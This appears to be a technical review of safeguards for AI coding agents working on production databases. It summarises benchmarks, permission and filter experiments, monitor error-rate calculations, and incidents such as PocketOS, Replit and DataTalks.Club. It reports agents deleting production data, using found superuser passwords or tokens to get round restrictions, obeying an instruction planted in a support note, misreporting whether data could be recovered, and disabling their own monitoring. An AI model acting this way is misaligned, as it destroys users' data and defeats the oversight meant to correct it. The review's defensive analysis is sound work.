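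The safe success rate depended most on how clearly the request identified its target. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest target, 8.6% of such runs were safe successes, and in 75.1% the agent changed a wrong object. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the safe success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Agents behaved almost the same when the blast radius was larger. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, with safe success rates of 42.4% and 43.0%. The result is limited because the test had only two levels of blast radius and only the wording signalled the danger. Still, it suggests that agents won't become more cautious by themselves when their actions could do more damage.

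Some agents asked for clarification instead of guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. The rate also depended on the program around the model, with Codex-5.1-mini asking three times as often under Codex as under OpenCode. Agents asked more often when the target was vague, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant.

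Overreach also varied with the type of system. On seven of the nine types, where a task usually changes one object such as a branch or a build file, agents acted too broadly in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Those tasks go through shared settings, so a change meant for one service can affect others. Ji and colleagues treat the 77.2% as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it comes from few tasks. A live orders table is probably more like these shared systems than like a code branch, since revenue reports and billing both depend on it.

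### Rules about actions and rules about resources

A rule that applies to all branch deletions either lets agents delete the wrong branch or stops them from cleaning up finished ones. A rule based on the resource being deleted can help. If engineers label finished branches "temporary" and the release branch "protected", the gateway can allow agents to delete only the temporary ones.

The labels have to be correct and detailed enough to separate the intended target from the wrong one. If two branches are labelled temporary and the user meant only one of them, the rule allows the action on either. In the shop, duplicates and genuine orders share a table, so a useful label would have to mark individual rows. Deciding which rows are duplicates is the job the engineer gave the agent.

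Labels are more practical for separating environments. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. They gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic coding projects, with hazards such as malicious instructions in files, tempting shortcuts and warnings that the model would find only by exploring the project. Even the best model committed a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs. A gateway can enforce a production label whether or not the agent reads the warnings.

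Kaya and colleagues ran the most direct test of rules on databases. They used a script, with no model involved, to run 22 typical mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. Without protection, 53 combinations of mistake and database engine led to permanent loss. They then repeated the mistakes with a least-privilege account, which could change rows but not table structures, and with a filter that blocked statements matching a list of dangerous patterns.

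| Mistake | Cases | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by the filter | Stopped by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mass delete | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmful change to a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a found superuser password | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Staging clean-up run on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
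| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement disguised to evade the filter | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop inside a transaction that the engine commits anyway | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 29 | 38 | 41 |

The filter's total of 38 is probably optimistic, because the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week. Dropping a table has its own command, so the filter stopped every drop, and least privilege stopped all except those run with a superuser password the agent had found. Both controls did much worse on mass deletes, which use the same command as ordinary work. The staging clean-up got through because the account could delete rows in both staging and production. A separate staging account with no rights in production would have stopped it, though the team didn't test one.

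Live agents showed the same pattern. On Valkey, agents lost original records in 48 of 432 trials with the default login and in none with the restricted account, because nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database. On PostgreSQL, they lost records in 21 of 432 trials with either account. About half of those losses came from an instruction that the researchers had planted in a support note, telling automated assistants to delete every cancelled order. The resulting DELETE was valid and permitted, and it was wrong only because the instruction came from the note.

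Blocking one command can also lead an agent to use another. When the restricted account couldn't empty or drop a table to free disk space, agents deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

The restricted accounts didn't clearly reduce success on simple, harmless tasks. The largest drop was 9 percentage points, on Cassandra, and could be due to chance. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the agents already failed most of these tasks with the default login, so the experiment couldn't have detected a drop there. However, the restricted accounts blocked schema changes that the user had requested. Of the 24 trials in which an agent used the planted superuser password, 18 involved such a change, so blocking legitimate work can lead agents to bypass the restrictions.

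### Predicting what a statement will do

A reviewing model could read a statement and try to predict which rows it will affect. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about MongoDB, a database that stores records as documents. Each question gave a model a search filter and a small collection, averaging about eight documents, and the model had to list exactly the documents the filter would match.

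The filters combined three or four features that are easy to misread. For example, a filter for values "greater than null" looks like a search for documents that have a value, but it matches nothing.

| Model | Correct from reading the filter | Correct when it could run a search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | 99.7% |
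| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 92.1% |

Everyday filters would be easier, but real collections are far larger. In 63% of its mistakes, Claude Opus 4.8 left out documents that the filter matched, which would make a delete look smaller than it was. GPT-5.5 more often made the opposite mistake of including documents that the filter did not match.

Running the search first nearly eliminated the errors for three of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes altered the filter before running it, so the database returned correct results for a different filter. A gateway can avoid this by running the agent's exact filter itself and giving the result to the reviewer.

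These results suggest that measuring an action's effect, through a dry run or on an isolated copy, works better than predicting it by reading the statement. But a correct list of what a statement would delete doesn't show whether those items should be deleted.

Repairing a live database also requires judgement about side effects. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 PostgreSQL problems while other work was running. Across 848 runs, agents fixed the problem in 19.6% but fixed it safely in only 12.4%, which suggests that more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint. The best agent fixed the problem safely in 17.9% of its runs, compared with 93.4% for a human database administrator. *DiagDBench* (2026), with 454 expert-annotated test problems, also found persistent weaknesses in database agents. Both benchmarks measure the agents themselves,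 so they show that controls are needed but not which ones would work.

### What guardrails fixed and what they blocked

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts both the failures that guardrails fixed and the good work they spoiled. The benchmark has 580 scenarios in customer service, email, calendars, business intelligence, finance and internal knowledge. None involves administering a database. In 182 scenarios, the agent meets a complication such as an error, missing data or a malicious instruction.

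Three guardrails checked each proposed tool call for invalid arguments, required calls that the agent had skipped, and redundancy or irrelevance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed all three checks. If it found a problem, it sent the agent an explanation, and the agent could revise its plan and try again up to twice. If the call still failed the checks, the system blocked it and alerted a person.

Without guardrails, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 429 scenarios and failed in 151. With them, it succeeded in 30 of the 151 but failed in 2 of the 429 it had previously passed. The guardrails improved all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, while safety instructions in the prompt improved Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 points.

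The 0.5% rate of spoiled work is encouragingly low, and letting the agent revise a rejected call probably helped. But many of the failures weren't harmful. Nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures in this setup came from leaving out a necessary call, which might leave an answer incomplete rather than damage data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and scored the results, so the guardrails and the scoring may miss the same errors.

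Another approach is to block actions that are hard to undo, without judging whether they are right. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that, before each change runs, looks for a way to reverse it. A person first writes down how to reverse each tool's effects. An exact inverse scores up to 1, an action that only partly offsets the effect scores less, and an effect outside the system scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80.

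The team tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six models. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate blocked 150 of that model's attempts to return delivered items, a normal customer request.

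Even the airline gains don't show that POLAR recognised harmful actions. In a separate test with one small model, the full gate raised the score by 0.080. A version with most of its reversal rules removed, which refused nearly every change, raised it by 0.087. If an agent's changes are often wrong, stopping almost all of them can improve its score. Kang and colleagues also had no independent labels showing which blocked actions were harmful, and they warn that the task score doesn't measure prevented harm.

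Reversibility and harm are different properties. Correctly deleting 20,000 duplicates would be irreversible without a snapshot, while a wrong price might be easy to change back. A gate like POLAR is therefore more useful for identifying which actions need extra care than for identifying which to forbid.

### The cost of missed harm and blocked work

Tightening any check's threshold usually reduces the harm it misses but increases the legitimate work it blocks. Auto mode's two-stage reviewer, for example, wrongly blocked very few ordinary calls but missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. By contrast, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which general-purpose monitors flagged about 70% of attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

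Harmful tasks are normally rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate can affect far more good tasks than bad ones. A simple estimate of the total cost is:

cost = n × [h × m × H + (1 − h) × b × B]

Here n is the number of tasks and h is the share that would do harm. The check misses a share m of the harmful tasks and blocks a share b of the good ones. H is the loss from each harmful task that goes ahead, and B is the loss from each good task that is blocked.

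Suppose the shop gives its agents 10,000 tasks, of which 10 would do harm, and each blocked task wastes $5 of someone's time. A monitor with the error rates from the replay would stop seven harmful tasks and block about 2,927 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the damage:

| | Each harmful task costs $20,000 | Each harmful task costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | $200,000 | $5,000 |
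| Monitor | $74,635 | $16,135 |

The monitor saves much more than it costs when the damage is expensive. If reliable undo reduces the cost of the damage to $500, the same monitor costs more than it saves. A team therefore can't choose a sensible threshold for a check without knowing how well it can recover from damage. The dollar amounts are assumptions. The monitors were tested against deliberate attacks, so they may do better or worse on honest mistakes.

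### How much newer models change

Most of these tests used models well behind those of late 2026. UnderSpecBench used two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, along with DeepSeek-V4. GuardianAgentBench included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, SABER included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and POLAR used mostly small models. MongoBench used more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-6 Astra is newer still.

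Newer models seem to overreach less. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive actions, including ones that lose data. These results cover only one company's models, and OpenAI designed the test after a particular incident and may have trained GPT-6 Astra to avoid similar behaviour.

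According to Anthropic, its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that it represents these actions as transgressive while taking them.

UnderSpecBench's percentages are therefore probably too high for the best current agents. Its finding about vague targets should change less, because even a more capable model can't determine which of two old branches the user meant if nothing in the project indicates it. A better model could request clarification, and rerunning the benchmark with GPT-6 Astra would show how often it does.

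### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have replayed the same incidents against all five kinds of control while counting both the harm prevented and the good work blocked. Kaya and colleagues came closest for databases, testing permissions, a filter and backups against the same mistakes. Restoring a backup recovered the protected rows every time, but there had been no legitimate changes since the backup for the restore to erase. They didn't test branches, canaries or approval. Cordon's comparison of existing defences tested each on only five workflows.

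A fuller experiment could recreate 100 documented incidents on a database with simulated customers placing orders and a billing job sending emails. Each incident would be paired with a harmless task that uses the same kind of command, just as the bad delete is paired with the correct delete of 20,000 duplicates. Researchers would run every task without controls, then with each control alone and with the most common combinations. They would measure rows permanently lost, harmless tasks blocked, delays, minutes of human attention, and external effects such as wrong emails.

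The people who choose the incidents shouldn't also set the rules, tests and thresholds, because someone who already knows about the 420,000 orders can easily pick a row cap that stops the DELETE. The experiment would also need recorded actions, so that every control gets the same input, and live agents, to show what an agent tries after a control blocks it, such as deleting rows when it can't empty the table.

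If a control stopped 90 of 100 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 83% to 94%, which is narrow enough to separate good controls from poor ones. Measuring how often a control blocks harmless tasks requires a larger sample. A control that blocked none of 100 harmless tasks could still have a true blocking rate as high as about 3%, or 300 in every 10,000. Lowering that upper limit to 0.5% would require about 600 harmless tasks with none blocked.

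## Is damage noticed and repaired in time?

Undo and gradual release can work even if nobody recognises a harmful action before it runs, but a person or program must notice the damage while a clean copy of the data still exists. Published incidents give a fair idea of how long it takes to notice that a whole database has disappeared, but much less information about how long it takes to notice that data still in place is wrong.

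### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental companies, lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. A single API call deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

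Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within 10 minutes. But PocketOS's recent backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data.

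On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Cooper both said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway said much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

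Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard held volume deletions for 48 hours, but an older API endpoint carried them out immediately. If the agent's call had triggered the same delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion within minutes. The call also spread to the linked backups and made them look unavailable. Railway's *Changelog #0288* records that volume deletions through the API now have the 48-hour delay, and Abdelwahab adds that backups now get a delay too.

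The two sides disagree on several points:

| Question | Crane, the day after the deletion | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the backups? | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups |
| Could the token have had fewer permissions? | No, every token has full power | Yes, but the interface didn't make the narrower options obvious |
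| How fast was the response? | No answer on recovery after 30 hours | Data restored 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane connected |

Both may be partly right about tokens. Railway's project tokens can restrict an agent to one project or environment, and a token restricted to staging might have prevented the loss. Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, so that one made for managing domains couldn't delete anything. Abdelwahab's description of project tokens doesn't mention such a limit.

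The disagreement about backups is harder to settle. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper said which copy Railway used for the restore. If it was a disaster backup, PocketOS depended on a copy that its founder apparently didn't know about and couldn't restore without Railway's staff.

Crane is also inconsistent about the response, quoting a reply from Cooper and later complaining in the same post that Cooper hadn't responded publicly. The outcome is clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored, apparently in full, and Abdelwahab agrees. Chandler's article, published a week after the recovery, still describes PocketOS as relying on the three-month-old backup.

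### Replit and DataTalks.Club

The Replit customer in July 2025 was Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing the company's agent by building an app. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Those numbers come from the agent's own account, so readers should treat them with some caution, especially because it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

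Lemkin discovered the loss when he returned to the project, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", but Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that Replit's rollback worked. These accounts could both be true if, as Vanlightly writes, Lemkin ran the rollback himself against the agent's advice. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

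*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) gives the best-documented timeline. Its author, Alexey Grigorev, founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code and Terraform on a new computer that lacked the state file, Terraform's list of the resources it manages. Terraform therefore treated the existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

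He then copied an archive containing the real state file from his old computer. The agent unpacked it, overwriting the new file, so Terraform's list now described production. At about 11 PM, the agent ran Terraform's destroy command, which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev had seen the agent propose the command and thought it sensible because he didn't know the list had changed.

He noticed the damage when the course website stopped loading. The console showed no snapshots, although the event log recorded one from 2 AM that day. He paid for a higher level of support at about midnight, and by 12:30 AM Amazon's staff had confirmed that they could see a snapshot he couldn't. It took them until about 10 PM to make it available. One recovered table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

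If the restored copy was the 2 AM snapshot, it would have lacked up to 21 hours of submissions, but Grigorev reports no such gap. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deleted its automated backups.

### A production database in the wrong field

In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and asked it to repair the schema. The agent used Prisma, a tool that compares a database's structure with the structure described in code. To do this, older versions of Prisma rebuild the structure in a separate, disposable database called a shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden of Prisma, 2026) explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent gave the live database's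 address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

Madden says the loss happened ten minutes into the session. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, the agent noticed it within minutes and told the developer. Backups and other sources supplied much of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for PocketOS or DataTalks.Club. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) relies on the developer's Reddit post and articles from two company websites. One of those articles dates the incident to early August, but Madden and Antipov had both written about it by 30 July. Madden's explanation of the mechanism is more reliable because it describes how Prisma's own software works, though it also promotes a new version that doesn't use a shadow database.

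In *Critical Bug Report*, which is even less certain, a user of Google's Antigravity agent describes a similar loss. The agent had apparently deleted every table while trying to reset an administrator's password. The user expected to recover the data by hand.

### The television series that no agent deleted

In October 2026, news spread that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a claim from unnamed sources quoted by the newspaper Aftonbladet. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* put the agent in its headline but also included TV4's denial.

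*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated the deletion and found that human error caused it, with no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in the outcome, but its investigation is better evidence than an anonymous claim, so this case shouldn't count as an agent incident. It is still a useful example of slow recovery. The backup had failed, and the editors' work existed only in the deleted version. They could cut the season again from the surviving raw footage, but the premiere moved to 2027.

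### Where the time went

| Incident | Time to damage | Time to notice | Time to restore | What restored the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | About two days, including 30 minutes for the restore | Backups held by Railway |
| Replit | Seconds, according to the agent | Until Lemkin returned to the project | Not reported | The platform's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | One command | Probably minutes | About 24 hours | A snapshot hidden from the customer |
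| Prisma case | Within 10 minutes of starting | Minutes | Not reported; recovery was partial | Backups, other sources and rebuilding |
| Television series (no agent) | Not reported | Not reported | Months | Re-editing the raw footage |

A total loss of data is easy to notice. At PocketOS, most of the delay came from finding out whether a copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. The restore itself took 30 minutes, less than 2% of the time the company was without its full data. Faster restore software would have made little difference, but an undo button that Crane could press would have saved nearly all of that time. At DataTalks.Club, a faster restore would have helped a lot, because Amazon's staff confirmed within about 90 minutes that a snapshot existed but then took about 21 hours to make it available.

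In three of the four agent cases, the first information also understated the chance of recovery. Replit's agent reported that a rollback was impossible, Railway's interface made the backups look unavailable, and Amazon's console showed no snapshot. An owner who believes such a message may start rebuilding on an old copy, and someone then has to merge the new records with the recovered ones. The owner could also give up and overwrite the storage that still holds the data.

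A 48-hour delay on deletions would probably have turned the losses at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club into short interruptions. If the delay covered only whole volumes or databases, it wouldn't have protected the developer who used Prisma, because Prisma dropped the tables without deleting the database itself.

A person started the recovery in every case, so none of these incidents tests automatic rollback. They suggest only that data is often recoverable after a sudden and obvious loss if there is a copy that the agent's credential can't access.

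### Damage that causes no outage

Quiet corruption leaves the database running and the tables full. Before the deletion, Lemkin had listed one form of it, "making up fake data", among the agent's recurring problems. An invented contact can have a valid name, company and email address, and saving it crashes nothing.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to convert foreign orders to dollars, and the agent uses an exchange rate that is 8% too high on 3,000 orders. The orders average $50 each, so the error adds $12,000 to total sales of $500 million, or 0.0024%. The row count doesn't change, no values are missing and the website still works. A test that compares the orders with payments and allows a 0.1% difference would also pass.

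The delay before deletion doesn't help either, because the agent overwrote the amounts instead of deleting the orders. The correct amounts survive only in a snapshot, a log or the payment company's records. The shop may not look for them until a customer complains or an accountant checks individual orders at the end of the month.

### Why most alarms can be false

A team could tighten its tests enough to catch errors this small, but many correct changes would then fail them too. Because harmful changes are rare, even a detector that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms.

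Suppose agents make 10,000 changes and 10 of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It then produces 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, because 1% of 9,990 is 99.9. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = h × d ÷ [h × d + (1 − h) × f]

Here h is the share of changes that are harmful, d is the share of harmful changes the detector catches, and f is the share of good changes it flags.

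0.001 × 0.9 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

Only about 8% of the alarms are right. Improving the detector's ability to catch harm barely changes this, while reducing false alarms changes it a lot:

| Harmful changes caught | Good changes flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
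| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A program that reversed every flagged change would undo about 100 good changes to undo nine bad ones. Some of those reversals would cause new damage, by discarding orders that customers had placed since the change or by returning a corrected price to its old, wrong value. An agent might also detect that its change was gone and make it again, which could set off the same alarm.

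A second check on the flagged changes would reduce false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the good ones. About eight harmful changes and five good ones remain, so 62% of the confirmed alarms are right. However, the two checks together catch 81% of the harmful changes instead of 90%. The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to unusual sales volumes, a holiday promotion could trigger both, and the second check would add little.

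### When automatic reversal is still worthwhile

Automatic reversal can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false, provided that a mistaken reversal costs much less than the harm a correct one prevents. With nine correct alarms and 100 false ones, reversing every flagged change is worthwhile only if the average harm prevented is more than 11 times the average cost of a mistaken reversal. If undoing a good change wastes $200 of work, the average harmful change would have to cost more than about $2,200.

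A mistaken reversal can do more damage the later it happens. The shop receives about seven orders a minute, so restoring the whole table puts seven orders at risk one minute after a change and 2,500 after six hours. A team could therefore let a program reverse a change within the first few minutes and require a person to decide after that.

Automatic reversal is easiest to justify when the damage is obvious. An orders table that suddenly has no rows is almost never normal, so a test for an empty table would produce very few false alarms, and a program could safely respond to it. Such a test might have shortened the recovery in the Prisma case, if the program had its own credential and a recent copy of the data. But people also notice an empty table quickly, so automatic reversal would mostly save time. They need the most help with quiet corruption, where automatic reversal is hardest to justify.

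When an alarm is uncertain, the program can stop further writes by the agent, hold back the billing job and protect the existing snapshots from deletion, without reversing anything. The engineer then has a clean copy to work from if the alarm is right, and the shop loses some time and storage if it is false.

### How long a clean copy lasts

A team can repair corrupted data from a snapshot only if it finds the error before the snapshot expires. Snowflake's default retention of one day is long enough to recover a missing table that users notice within hours, but not to correct a wrong exchange rate that an accountant finds at the end of the month.

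Suppose errors are equally likely on each day of a 30-day month, and the shop finds all of them in a check on the last day. If the shop keeps snapshots for seven days, a clean one still exists for errors made in the last seven days, which are 23% of the total. If the shop needs three more days to trace each error to its cause, the share falls to 13%.

| Retention | Errors with a clean snapshot on the day of the check | After three days of investigation |
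|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 0% |
| 7 days | 23% | 13% |
| 30 days | 100% | 90% |
| 33 days | 100% | 100% |

Retention should therefore cover the longest gap between checks plus the time to investigate and restore. The team can either keep snapshots longer or check more often. A weekly check with three days of investigation would need only 10 days of retention.

Longer retention takes more storage. If agents and customers rewrite 50 GB of a table's files each day, 33 days of old versions take up about 1.65 TB. A compromise that uses less storage is to keep daily snapshots for a week and weekly ones for three months. But the last clean weekly copy may be up to seven days older than the error, and an engineer would have to separate the error from a week of legitimate changes.

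Delay also makes the repair harder. After a month, the shop has 300,000 new orders, which would be lost if the engineer returned the whole table to an old snapshot. Instead, the engineer has to find the 3,000 wrong amounts and correct them individually. Reports and invoices based on those amounts need correcting too, and more of them accumulate the longer the error lasts.

Grigorev's new backup routine protects against deletion better than against corruption. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database, counts the rows in one table to confirm that it works, and deletes the previous night's restored copy. This is a good way to test that a backup can be restored, and few people do it daily. But a backup full of wrong values would pass the row count, and by the second night the only ready-to-use copy would contain them. He also exports separate backups to cloud storage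 and keeps old versions of the files there, which could help if an error surfaces later.

### Repairs and metrics that mislead

A program that decides whether to keep or undo a change needs a measure of success, but that measure can improve while the problem remains. STRATUS, for example, commits a repair if alerts and failures haven't increased. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, reported that eight of its repairs on the ITBench benchmark worked by restarting programs. The benchmark had put the faults into the running programs, so restarting removed them.

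Restarting is often a sensible first response, and it did solve the problems in the benchmark. In production, though, a restart often leaves the cause in place, such as a wrong saved setting or a bad record. Suppose the shop's checkout slowly uses up memory and crashes every six hours. A restart clears the alerts within a minute, so STRATUS's rule would keep it as a successful repair, but the checkout would crash again six hours later. A check that waited seven hours would catch this, but by then undoing anything would put more customers' work at risk.

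A restart can hide damage to data even more completely. If a checkout fault has stored 20,000 orders twice, restarting the program may stop new duplicates and clear every alert, but the existing duplicates stay in the table. Fu and colleagues found leftover damage of this kind in many of Incident-Arena's failed trials.

Database counters can be similarly misleading. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an investigation in which PostgreSQL's count of deleted rows was close to zero for every table, although the data was gone. Something had dropped and recreated the tables, and the new tables started with new counters. A circuit breaker that monitored the number of deleted rows would not have tripped. Comparing each table's current size with its size in the last snapshot would have revealed the loss immediately.

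Benchmarks could test whether agents notice and repair damage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* ranks evaluations by how strong a claim they support, and places tests of canaries and rollback at the top. By its standard, an agent that makes the correct final change hasn't demonstrated safe autonomy if it can't detect a bad canary or prepare a rollback. For data systems, such a test should include a repair that clears every alert but leaves some records wrong.

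### What incident collections can establish

Several organisations collect AI incidents. Whether their collections are a better basis for judgement than a handful of well-known cases depends on how cases enter them and whether anyone updates the entries.

The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to write its summaries, which carry a notice that they don't represent the organisation's official views. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists significant data loss but omits the recovery, and it classifies PocketOS's car rental software under real estate. Another entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, on DataTalks.Club, also omits the recovery. A researcher who counted permanent losses from these two summaries would get two, but the correct number is probably zero.

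Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. With that many cases, it is implausible that such accidents are isolated. But Cyera sells AI security products, including one for monitoring agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period.

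Broader definitions produce larger counts. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Most of these may not involve lost data. Adding the collections together would also count well-known incidents such as PocketOS more than once.

All these collections probably miss most quiet corruption, because a case can enter them only after someone has noticed it, traced it to an agent and made it public. Quiet corruption could be far more common than wiped databases even if the collections contain mostly wipes. To use invented rates, if one in 10 wiped databases is publicly reported but only one in 1,000 cases of quiet corruption is, a collection with 90 wipes and 10 corruptions would represent 900 wipes and 10,000 corruptions.

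Publicity may also have affected how well the recoveries went. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and the data came back after Crane and Cooper connected directly. A customer with no audience might have waited longer. But companies that recover quickly have little reason to publish an account, so the collections may omit many successful uses of undo.

Hosting providers could supply much better evidence from their own records. A provider could ask what caused each restore its customers requested in a year, then publish how long the damage went unnoticed and whether a clean copy still existed. These records would include small losses and routine recoveries that never reach the news, but they would still miss corruption that nobody has found. A team can estimate that only by planting known errors in a test copy and timing how long its checks take to find them.

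## Do the controls cover every route and keep working?

A row cap in the tool gateway can't stop a delete that reaches the database another way, and a snapshot can't restore data if the same mistake deletes the snapshot. The control a team relies on most has to cover every route to the data and be working when the mistake happens. Published incidents give reasons to doubt that controls meet either requirement.

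### Four common gaps

**Broad credentials within reach.** PocketOS's agent could delete the production volume because an unrelated file contained a powerful token. It is safer to keep powerful credentials in the gateway and give the agent one that covers only its current task and expires within, say, an hour. Least privilege also has to apply to anything the agent can find, so an engineer should search the files and settings it can read and cancel any credentials there.

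**Interfaces without the newer checks.** Companies often add a check to one interface and leave the others unchanged. Railway, for example, delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through other interfaces. *Code Orange* (2025) describes a similar gap at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites. Cloudflare released new software gradually and could revert it automatically, but its configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds, and two of them caused global outages in late 2025. The remedy is to put the check in a layer that every interface uses, such as the database engine, and to retire any interface that can't use it. Bauplan's aborted-branch problem needs the same approach, with a check on every merge and not only on pipeline runs.

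An agent that can delete a database may also be able to delete its backups. At DataTalks.Club, one command removed the database and every snapshot its owner could see. A team can keep copies in a separate account that the agent can't reach, with a lock that prevents anyone from deleting them before a set date. The backup program then needs permission only to add copies. The lock also prevents the team from freeing the storage early or promptly erasing a customer's personal data from the copies.

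An agent that edits code may also have write access to the policies, tests or alert settings that apply to it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Teams should keep rules and monitoring settings where agents can't write to them. They also need a separate alarm that goes off when a monitor stops reporting, because a disabled monitor otherwise looks the same as one that has found no problems.

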